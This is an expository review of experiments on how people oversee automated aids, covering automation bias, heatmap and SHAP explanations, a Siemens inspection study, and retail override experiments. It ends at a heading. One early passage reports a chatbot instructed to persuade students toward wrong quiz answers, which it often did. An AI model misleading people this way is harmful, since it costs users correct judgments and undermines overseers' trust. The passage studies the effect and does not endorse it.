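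Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments ended with a question that the student was unsure about. A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. It ended with a question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the chatbot's answer was always wrong. The table gives the share of students who adopted the chatbot's answer to the final question.

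| Final question | Feedback after each answer? | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%). With feedback, students relied on the bad chatbot much less, though 61% of those who were unsure still took its advice after watching it fail four times in a row.

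Students relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they saw proof of errors. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that opacity erodes trust, because the students followed the chatbot before it had any track record, even though they could not see how it reached its answers. In the second experiment, students rated the consistently wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the consistently right one, but followed both about equally.

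Students' own knowledge gave them some protection against the chatbot's errors. On the first question, which students had usually answered with confidence, the chatbot won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On final questions that students were unsure about, it won no more often when it was right than when it was wrong. An overseer with no independent evidence may have much the same difficulty telling a system's right answers from its wrong ones.

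In the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 42% of students in conversation, but only 17% when it just stated an answer. An inspection camera that only gives a score may therefore be less persuasive than a chat assistant that talks an operator through a fault. However, the students were answering quiz questions, and the chatbot, unlike an ordinary faulty system, had instructions to persuade them. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

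Other recent work concerns how trust falls and recovers. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which obvious errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it. The paper's own experiment, a simulated course-planning task with 157 participants, reversed the roles, with a human adviser making mistakes and an AI sometimes catching them. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though the final plan was always correct, but they did not trust the AI more for having caught it.

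People can also rely too little on a good system. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, participants were about as confident in their own judgment as in a system that was significantly better than they were at telling signals from noise. If a factory's network improves, the inspectors may therefore keep overriding it as often as before.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

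After receiving a warning, 43% of Manzey's students still followed the wrong diagnosis. Experiencing a failure seems to work better than a warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a similar life-support task to study the effect of encountering a failure of the aid during practice. Manzey and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that participants who had never encountered a failure were more inclined to accept diagnoses without proper checks. In the 2008 experiment, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In Manzey's second experiment, a failure also affected people more strongly than a period in which the aid worked well.

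Practice with failures takes training time, and more thorough checks will slow the response to later alarms, including the many where the aid is right. Practice may also do little for people who look at a reading that contradicts the aid but fail to take it in. A factory could continue the practice on the job by occasionally adding a faulty board with a falsely high score. This would make failures less rare and help measure how many of the network's errors the inspector catches. The factory would have to make sure that none of these boards reached a customer.

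Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect probably depends heavily on what people are accountable for. An inspector has a reason to use the tester when accountable for accuracy, but a reason to skip it when accountable for the number of boards per hour. Accountability can also backfire when overseers doubt that they could justify an override.

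A third remedy is to make the overseer judge the case before she sees the advice. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports that time pressure made decisions worse, and that an aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. But the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have alone. Judging first also takes time. An inspector with ten seconds per board might have to spend most of them forming a view before seeing the score, which would remove much of the benefit of the network.

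Jones's experiments give another reason for caution, because many students gave up correct answers even though all of them had committed to an answer and stated their confidence in it before seeing the chatbot's advice. Judging first was clearly not enough to prevent this, though it may have helped somewhat. The experiments cannot show whether it did, because they had no group that saw the advice first.

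Quick feedback made a bigger difference in those experiments. It is feasible where the correct answer is soon known, but much harder in hiring or pricing. A factory, for example, can test a sample of boards electrically and tell inspectors the same day which of their decisions were wrong. The factory has to run the tests, and inspectors need time to look at the results.

Changes to the screen have been less successful. Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to reduce complacency by moving the automated task's display to the centre of the screen. Neither worked, probably because people can look at a display while thinking about something else. Parasuraman's results suggest giving the overseer no other tasks, but that means paying someone only to watch, and a short experiment is unlikely to show whether boredom cancels the benefit.

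Companies might also choose people who are less prone to complacency. Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure complacent attitudes to monitoring and gave it to 475 people online. Those with more complacent attitudes said they would check automation less often in imagined situations (a correlation of −0.42). The participants did not monitor any automation, so this is too little evidence for assigning jobs.

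### From a two-hour session to a night shift

Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to the groups, so the aid probably caused the difference between the groups. If newly trained, alert people who have just heard a warning make this mistake within two hours, plant managers have no good reason to assume that their own operators won't make it.

The experiments are much less informative about how often it would happen in a plant. A first failure can surprise each person only once, so the 43% is based on 42 observations. Even for similar students doing the same task, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 58%. The students had also seen only 18 correct diagnoses since the experiment proper began, whereas an operator may have seen thousands, over years in which her manual skills were fading as Bainbridge described.

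Experienced operators also have advantages over the students. They know how their plant normally behaves, can ask colleagues, and have a reason to be careful because they may be hurt if it explodes, while the students risked nothing and received 70 euros. It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the effects of boredom and habit. Of the 18 pooled experiments, 14 used students and three used experts. The experts showed much the same pattern as everyone else, but three experiments are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

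Laboratories can reproduce the fatigue of a night shift. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) studied sleep-deprived people using decision aids, because researchers knew little about how an operator's condition changes the effects of automation. In the pooled data, their experiment shows the usual trade-off. As the aid did more, routine work improved but manual work after a breakdown got worse. A plant that runs at night should therefore test whether its night-shift operators can take over at four in the morning.

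## Experiments on whether explanations improve oversight

Manzey's life-support aid diagnosed a fault, and the students had to work out whether the diagnosis was right. An explanation of its reasoning might have helped them, and that hope motivates much research on explainable AI. Experiments have shown fairly often that explanations stop people from rejecting correct advice, but much less often that they help people reject wrong advice, which is the main reason to have an overseer.

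### How heatmaps and feature scores work

The simplest way to make a heatmap of what influenced a network's score is to cover a small patch of the photograph, run the network again and note how much the score changes, then repeat this for every patch. If covering one capacitor moves a board's score from 31 to 85, the capacitor gets a strong colour. Other methods use the network's internal numbers to calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In factory inspection, engineers often instead train a network to redraw photographs of faultless boards. Such a network tends to redraw a faulty board as if it were faultless, so differences between the photograph and the redrawn image show the suspected defect.

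SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is commonly used on measurements such as sensor readings. It divides credit for a model's prediction among the model's inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together.

Suppose a model gives a typical pump a 10% risk of failing this week, and gives a pump that is hot and vibrating strongly a 70% risk. SHAP shares out the 60 extra points by running the model on mixtures of the two pumps. With strong vibration and a typical temperature the risk is 30%, and with a high temperature and typical vibration it is 20%. Vibration therefore adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if it comes after temperature (from 20 to 70). SHAP takes the average, and does the same for temperature:

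Vibration: ½ × [(30 − 10) + (70 − 20)] = 35

Temperature: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (70 − 30)] = 25

The technician sees that vibration added 35 points and temperature added 25. With more readings, SHAP averages each reading's contribution over every order in which the readings could be added, and programs usually approximate this average.

These scores don't show how the model works. In this example, vibration alone adds 20 points, heat alone adds 10, and the two together add another 30. A second model might add 35 points for strong vibration and 25 for heat, and SHAP would give it the same scores. But if the technician cooled the pump to a typical temperature, the predicted risk would fall to 30% under the first model and 45% under the second.

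The mixtures can also be unrealistic. If strongly vibrating pumps always run hot, the model was not trained on any cool ones that vibrate strongly, and its output for such a pump may be meaningless. A heatmap made by covering patches has the same weakness, because a network trained without grey squares on its boards may classify one as a defect. A heatmap made by redrawing the board shows where the board looks unusual, which may not be what lowered its score. Even an accurate heatmap shows only which part of the board affected the score, without identifying what in that part mattered.

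An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the machine it monitors. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanation methods often highlight "suppressor variables", which have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model interpret its other inputs. For instance, the temperature of the factory hall may be unrelated to pump failures, but a model can use it to judge whether a pump is hot because of a fault or because of the weather. A technician who sees hall temperature ranked high in the explanation may wrongly conclude that the weather is damaging the pump.

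Users can read an interpretable model directly. If the model is "10%, plus 35 points for strong vibration, plus 25 for heat", a technician can work out what it would predict for any pump. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of the model, so it can misdescribe the model without anything on the screen showing the error. However, an interpretable model can still be wrong about the pump, and people don't necessarily follow it more. In a field experiment at a fashion company, employees accepted an opaque model's advice more readily than advice they could inspect.

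### The Siemens factory experiment

The best evidence that explanations help in a factory comes from Senoner and colleagues' experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. All 56 available workers on one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years of work experience. Each judged the same 200 photographs, 28 of which showed defective boards, for a total of 9,600 assessments.

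Every worker saw the AI's quality score and a picture of a defect-free board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked suspected defects. Both groups saw the same scores. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but they did not know how often it was wrong.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would score 50%, despite judging 86% of these boards correctly.

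| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Average time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% did better than the AI alone.

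If the averages in the table are treated as fixed rates and both kinds of error as equally serious, oversight with heatmaps reduces errors when the AI is wrong more than about 1.4% of the time. Without heatmaps, the threshold is about 7.0%. Senoner and colleagues do not report these thresholds, which are calculated here from their published averages. By similar arithmetic, the AI was wrong on about 5 of the 200 boards, or 2.5%, which lies between the two thresholds. Workers with heatmaps would reduce these 5 errors to about 3, while workers with only the score would increase them to about 13.

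Nearly all of this difference comes from workers overruling correct predictions. A typical worker without a heatmap did so about 13 times, compared with about 3 times for a worker with one. On average, workers in both groups left less than one wrong prediction uncorrected. Even those who saw only the score caught most of the network's errors, because they could compare the board with the picture of a faultless one. The heatmap mainly helped workers accept correct predictions, for example by drawing their attention to a small missing component they would otherwise have overlooked.

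The evidence about catching errors is more limited than it looks from the percentages, because every worker was tested on the same wrong predictions, for about five photographs. The published figures are consistent with 26 workers with heatmaps failing to correct 4 of 130 wrong predictions, and 22 workers without heatmaps failing to correct 15 of 110. The difference is statistically significant, but five other mistakes by the network might have been harder to spot.

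A factory might also care much more about missed defects than about scrapped good boards, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge. By that standard, workers with heatmaps did almost no better than the AI alone, finding 93.0% of defective boards compared with its 92.9%. Their advantage was that they rejected fewer good boards.

Defects were also more common in the experiment (14% of boards) than in these workers' normal work. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, since both saw the same boards. But an inspector who sees a defect only once or twice a shift may stop looking carefully at the heatmap.

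It is also unclear how much the heatmap worked as an explanation. Senoner and colleagues note that it contained no information beyond what the AI already had, but it did show the worker where to inspect. An arrow pointing to the suspected defect might have worked just as well, even if it explained nothing about the network. No group in the experiment saw an arrow, so this possibility was not tested.

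### Radiologists with the same kind of help

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but this time entirely because the radiologists accepted more of the correct predictions (82.1% with heatmaps and 72.4% without). They overruled fewer of the wrong predictions with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%).

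The AI was wrong on only about five X-rays, so the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% may be due to chance. Still, these figures are no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's errors.

On the same assumptions as before, the radiologists' review would reduce the number of errors only if the AI were wrong more than 26% of the time with heatmaps, or 32% without. The AI was wrong about 10% of the time, so by the override calculation their review would add errors. But radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. Missing a possible cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so it would be a mistake to replace these radiologists with the AI just because they made more errors in total.

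One likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that the factory workers could compare the place marked by the heatmap with a picture of a faultless board, and see whether a component was missing. Radiologists have no picture of how a patient's lungs would look without a lesion. If the heatmap marks a faint shadow, they still have to decide what it is, and the colour may make a harmless shadow look more suspicious. The experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy, which was much lower on X-rays than on circuit boards.

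### Accurate explanations in simulated missions

A heatmap may fail to help people because it misrepresents the network. Several experiments with simulated ships and vehicles avoid this problem because the researchers programmed the aids themselves, so they could show people what the aid had actually taken into account.

The clearest result comes from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). The 193 participants, students and members of the public, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an automated aid. Everyone saw the aid's scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to others. Half also saw how the aid had calculated them, including which hazards it had counted and how much each had raised or lowered a score. If the aid overlooked a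 thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was on the map but missing from the chart, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the two.

With the fuller display, people correctly accepted good advice 94% of the time, compared with 88% with the simpler display, by a strict measure that also required them to judge whether the aid's information was accurate. Their correct decisions also took an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 18.0. The benefit was largest when the aid was right only 65% of the time. In that condition, people with the simpler display rejected too much good advice.

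But the fuller display didn't help people reject bad advice. When the aid was 90% reliable, participants rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. Participants who had the fuller display and the 65% reliable aid rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable aid examined the display less closely, though the study did not track where anyone looked. This would be the same problem that Manzey found, where people failed to use evidence of the mistake that was on the screen.

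*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found that an explanation raised trust without improving decisions. In the experiment, 126 people moved a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was following or hunting it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining the choice, such as how many of the last 15 moves the suspect had copied.

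In earlier versions of the task, people were right about half the time without the aid, and 75% of the time with it. The explanation raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed wrong advice 74% of the time with the explanation and 68% without, a difference that could easily be chance. They seemed to read the explanation, because they paused for longer when it first appeared. But once the aid had pointed to the right ship, participants judged its behaviour correctly 93% of the time with or without the explanation, so they could already see what the explanation described.

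Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested explanations of an aid that helps avoid collisions at sea. In an earlier study, student navigators had often ignored the aid's correct advice to turn left because it broke a navigation rule they had learned. The researchers made the aid take the rule into account and told 72 students about this beforehand. These students followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in the earlier study, mainly because they were more willing to turn left. They also followed less of its wrong advice (68% compared with 85%), although each student received only four wrong recommendations. The explanation may not have caused these improvements, because the researchers also changed the aid and did not randomly assign students between the two studies.

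In a second experiment, 56 students received advice from the aid, and half of them also saw how confident it was in each recommendation. Seeing the confidence figures made no significant difference to trust, safety or how often students followed the advice. One problem may have been that the figures varied much less than the aid's actual accuracy. On the hardest problems the aid was right 59% of the time but displayed a confidence of 65–69%, while on the easiest it was always right but displayed 75–80%. The figures also gave the students nothing to check, so a student who saw "67%" would know to be careful but not which way to turn.

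These disappointing results may not be typical. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation. But people can become more accurate on average just by following good advice more often. To know whether explanations improve oversight, researchers have to report separately how people respond when the aid is wrong, as Gegoff and colleagues did.

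### Maintenance decisions on a press line

There is much less evidence on machine maintenance, where a wrong decision can stop a line or injure someone. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, studied three experienced operators from a car manufacturer's press line. They worked at a simulated control panel with data from a hydraulic press, including oil temperature, piston pressure and vibration. Each operator handled the same four faults twice, once with a black-box display of warnings and error codes and once with a display that added causes, confidence cues and recommended repairs.

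Apak reports that operators put more effort into making sense of the black-box warnings and that their trust in that display was less stable. With the fuller display, their trust was more balanced and they understood the situation better. These observations are plausible, but the paper gives no figures for them, even though Apak measured response time, accuracy, workload and trust. The operators met each fault twice, so they may have done better the second time because they remembered it. The fuller display also recommended a repair, which could have helped even without an explanation.

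The paper also includes a table comparing workload, trust and waste under manual work and under an "ideal" explainable system. The experiment tested neither, so the table is an argument for explainable systems rather than evidence that they work. Apak calls the study exploratory and warns against generalising from it. A manufacturer could use the study to design a larger trial, but it is not a reason to expect fewer breakdowns.

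### The case against explaining black boxes

Afroogh and colleagues, in a position paper with nearly 50 authors, argue that trying to explain black boxes to their users is misconceived. Their central argument is that a complete account of a network with millions of adjustable numbers would overwhelm anyone who tried to use it, while an account simple enough to understand must leave out or distort what the network does. If a simple account were completely faithful, people could use it instead of the network.

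They add that explanations tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary. In the Siemens factory, that would be for boards that score just above or below 90, where an inspector probably needs the most help. They also cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from a bad system, but the biased advice could have misled them by itself, so the study doesn't show that the explanations did the damage. Senoner and colleagues cite the same study for a more favourable result, that explanations improved accuracy by 1.5 points relative to AI without them.

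Afroogh and colleagues propose having experts verify and certify what AI systems produce instead of asking users to understand the systems. Like London, they compare AI systems to medicines that doctors use without fully understanding them. They don't object to interpretable models or to engineers using explanation methods to find bugs.

Their dilemma is a good reason to doubt any product that claims to show a network's full reasoning, but it is a weaker objection to more modest explanations. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and it can be useful without describing the network's reasoning at all. The Siemens heatmap showed workers little about how the network calculated its score, but it helped them decide whether the score was right. It was, in effect, a tool for the kind of verification that Afroogh and colleagues recommend. Certification alone would not have helped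 them do this, because a certificate, like a good track record, doesn't identify individual errors.

The simulated missions also suggest that people can miss an aid's errors even when its explanations are faithful. Gegoff's participants saw the aid's actual calculation and still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations when it was usually reliable. Replacing a black box with an interpretable model may therefore not help a company's overseers catch more errors, though it does let engineers inspect the model's rules for mistakes before anyone uses it.

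### What makes an explanation useful

An explanation is more likely to help if it leads people to evidence they can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly found the underlying evidence more useful than any other information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. These findings are self-reported, so they don't show that the evidence made participants' decisions more accurate.

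Some explanations draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations for an AI's recommended changes to a shift plan, but the explanations did not significantly affect how many recommendations they accepted or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Reading the explanation seems to have replaced checking, perhaps because reading a reason for a change can feel like examining the change. By contrast, an inspector has to look at the circuit board to use a heatmap on it.

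Giving people evidence they can check is not enough if a system's reliability leads them to stop checking, as may have happened in Gegoff's experiment. A factory would therefore have to test a heatmap on boards that the network gets wrong, after inspectors have spent weeks getting used to the network being right. The Siemens workers used their heatmaps for at most 35 minutes.

How much expertise people need depends on the explanation. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online with no inspection experience, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Almost anyone can compare a marked spot on a board with the same spot in a reference picture. The radiologists, by contrast, averaged 13.5 years' experience but overruled only about half of the AI's wrong predictions.

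*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, concludes that data scientists can interpret the lists of feature scores that SHAP and similar methods produce, but that operators can rarely act on them. It gives the example of a system that monitors workers' fatigue. SHAP identified chest sensor movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest signs of fatigue, and a dashboard displayed these with a fatigue score. But the dashboard didn't show whether a supervisor should give the worker a break, move her to another station or do nothing.

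Plain language doesn't entirely solve this. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) tested written explanations of machine-learning models in manufacturing. Developers rated them consistently well, while workers' ratings varied more, partly because the explanations used undefined technical terms. Participants wanted a short summary first, with details available if needed. The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they made better decisions, and Patton's experiment shows that the two can differ.

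Explanations also have to fit the time available. The Siemens workers took about five seconds per board, long enough to glance at a coloured patch but not to read a paragraph. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that their fuller display sped people up because it used symbols and bars, whereas most earlier studies had used text. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of explaining predictions about business processes, using feature scores, rules or counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Both the style of the explanation and how accurate people thought the AI was significantly affected their decisions.

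A company can save time during the task by explaining the system in advance, as Pharmer and colleagues did with their navigation aid. But an inspector trained in how the network scores solder joints would still have to examine each board to find which scores were wrong.

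## Field experiments on employees who override algorithms

The Siemens researchers knew which circuit boards were defective, so they could check every worker's answers. A retailer cannot check its employees' decisions this way, because nobody knows the right price for a coat or the right number of handbags to send to a store. But it can let employees override an algorithm for some randomly chosen products, prevent them from doing so for the rest, and compare the revenue. This measures how much money the overrides gain or lose, even if nobody can tell which of them were mistakes.

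### Two forecasting models at a fashion company

At Tapestry, the New York company behind Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out, and if too many, the stock sits unsold. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how allocators used two models that performed about equally well.

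Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two models that advised allocators. The interpretable one was a weighted average of a product's sales over the previous three weeks. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and allocators could not easily follow how it reached its recommendations. Each model advised on half of the decisions, and both gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgments.

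When allocators felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted the opaque model's advice more readily and performed better with it. Overruling the interpretable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They call one explanation overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting an interpretable model's recommendation because one overestimates one's understanding of the process behind it. In an invented example, a store sold 4, 4 and then 10 of a handbag over three weeks, and the model gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, so it forecasts sales of 7. The allocator can see that last week's 10 pushed the forecast up, decides that a coach party must have come through, and sends 4. She understands the arithmetic but may be wrong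 about why sales rose. If an opaque model had forecast 7, she could not have seen which week's sales pushed the forecast up, so she would have had no specific figure to dismiss.

The other explanation, which DeStefano and colleagues call "social proofing", is that allocators knew respected peers with the same experience had helped develop and test the opaque model. This knowledge reassured them when they were unsure what to do.

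The experiment can't separate these explanations. The two models differed in their data and complexity as well as in how easy they were to follow. Brown quotes the researchers attributing the result to the combination of peer involvement and a model that allocators could not interrogate. Allocators might also have accepted the three-week average if respected colleagues had built it. A cleaner test would try an interpretable model and an opaque one, each with peer involvement for some allocators and without it for others.

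The result is still evidence against the claim that people rely less on what they can't understand. It is weaker evidence about trust, because an allocator may follow a model only because she can't find anything to argue with. Following the opaque model helped because its advice was good. Since both models performed well, comparing them doesn't show which would make it easier for allocators to notice bad advice, such as a recommendation to keep sending handbags to a store that is closed for repairs.

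Peer involvement has a similar limitation. An endorsement from a colleague who has tested a model on real stores is useful, but employees may still rely on it after conditions have changed from those she tested. It also doesn't help them decide which of this week's recommendations to reject.

### Price changes at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default and people can override them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of those overrides. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

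Every week the algorithm forecasts how many of each product will sell in each country at 15 discount levels. It then chooses the discounts, from 0% to 70%, that it predicts will yield the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each specialize in a narrow range of products such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the resulting prices and can propose lower ones but not higher ones. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, so nobody reviews individual price changes.

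At Zalando, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. There is good reason to let category managers intervene, because they can spot fashion trends that are hard to put into data. But they always propose the same discount in every country, which saves effort but ignores differences in demand. Interviews also confirmed that they sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked. This is consistent with the common claim that people distrust opaque algorithms, but the opposite happened at Tapestry.

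Huelden and colleagues began with a pilot covering 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, they included only overrides that the company's forecasts ranked in the bottom half. For 15 days they blocked the overrides for some randomly chosen groups of products and let the rest through. They randomised whole groups of similar products because a customer who finds one coat too expensive may buy another. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

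The full test covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, however promising it looked. The table shows how blocking affected products whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Pilot (bottom-ranked overrides) | Full test (all overrides) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
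| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% increase was probably calculated from a small total, because with the overrides in place, one half of the pilot's products averaged a profit and the other half averaged a loss. With a small starting total, even a small gain in euros is a large percentage increase. For example, a rise in profit from 1 euro to 3.37 euros is also an increase of 237%.

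The 38% fall in revenue in the full test likewise applies only to products that managers had repriced, about 7% of product-country combinations. Across the whole assortment, neither revenue nor profit changed significantly. Prices in the blocked groups fell very slightly on average, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to the algorithm balancing the overall price level. If they are right, the algorithm lowered some other prices when managers could no longer make their own cuts.

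Both tests were also short for a business that sells by the season. Products with blocked overrides sold far fewer units, and two weeks is too short to show whether Zalando later had to discount the unsold stock more steeply. The pilot is therefore good evidence that many price cuts were unprofitable at the time, but weaker evidence about profit over a whole season.

### Choosing which overrides to block

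Profit did not change significantly in the full test, partly because good and bad overrides offset each other. To separate them, Huelden and colleagues used the company's forecasts to compare the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price for each proposed override, then ranked the overrides by the difference.

The ranking worked fairly well. In the pilot, the profit gain from blocking overrides was 58% smaller for the better-ranked products than for the worse-ranked ones. In the full test, blocking the better half of all overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but that result was not statistically significant. The two effects differed by about 43 percentage points. Zalando could therefore expect to earn more by blocking low-ranked overrides and allowing high-ranked ones than by treating them all alike.

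The ranking relies on the company's own forecast, but one of the main reasons to have a manager is to correct bad forecasts. In an invented example, a coat costs Zalando 60 euros and the algorithm prices it at 100. The forecast is 50 sales at that price, for a profit of 2,000 euros. A manager proposes a price of 80, where the forecast is 60 sales and a profit of 1,200 euros, so the system blocks her change. But she has noticed that the style is going out of fashion. The coat would actually sell 10 times at 100 euros and 40 times at 80, so her price would have doubled the profit from 400 euros to 800.

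The experiments compared real profits, so they show that such cases didn't outweigh the bad overrides on average, but not that the filter would work when the forecast itself fails. If demand for coats collapses in a mild winter and the forecast misses it, the filter may block hundreds of sensible price cuts in the same week.

Silently blocking a manager's overrides can also weaken oversight indirectly, by leaving her with what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She may believe she has fixed a problem that is still there, and if she finds out that her changes have no effect, she has less reason to keep looking for problems. A two-week experiment that she doesn't know about can't measure this second effect.

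Huelden and colleagues make a reasonable case that the filter can also give a manager more freedom when she and the model agree. Because the algorithm's forecasts are sometimes unreliable, it works within limits, for example on how far a price may move in a week. A manager can go beyond those limits. If the forecast also favours her price, the company has two reasons to think the limit was too strict.

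But that makes it a tool for finding agreement, although an overseer matters most when she disagrees. A company that wants both profit and oversight could send low-ranked overrides to a second person instead of deleting them, and tell managers what happened to each one. It could also let a small random share through to keep testing whether the ranking still works. A sudden run of profitable overrides in that share would be a warning that the forecast had gone wrong.

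### When merchants know more than the tool

In an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, the value of overrides also depended on the product. A tool recommended which parts to remove from which stores, and the retailer's merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep a part on the shelf. For each of 4,397 parts, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the other 85%. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

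The merchants did increase profit on parts whose sales were still growing, but they lost money on mature and declining parts. One likely reason is that past sales don't predict demand for a new part well, while a merchant may know that a popular car is about to come out of warranty and that its owners will soon be shopping for parts. This fits the override calculation, in which a person is more likely to help when the system is wrong more often.

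On this evidence, a company could let merchants overrule the tool only on growing products. This rule would be easier to explain to staff than a ranking based on predicted margins, and it wouldn't depend on the forecast for each product. But it would still stop a merchant with good information about an old part from overruling the tool.

A later experiment had a much more favourable result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a spare-parts chain whose merchants could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. The experiment involved 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, the merchants' adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

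The contrast suggests that the effect of an override depends on where in the process a person intervenes. A merchant who corrects a forecast only has to judge demand, because the algorithm still works out how much stock that demand justifies, while a merchant who overrules the final decision has to do both. However, nobody randomly assigned merchants to one kind of override or the other, so differences in the products or the decisions could also explain why one experiment found a loss and the other a gain.

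The direction of an adjustment seems to matter too. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. A merchant who keeps a part that the tool recommends removing is also counting on higher sales, so the losses on mature parts may partly reflect the same optimism. Zalando's managers could only lower prices, but that can also be optimistic if they overestimate how many buyers a discount will attract.

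### Workers who ignore or adapt the instructions

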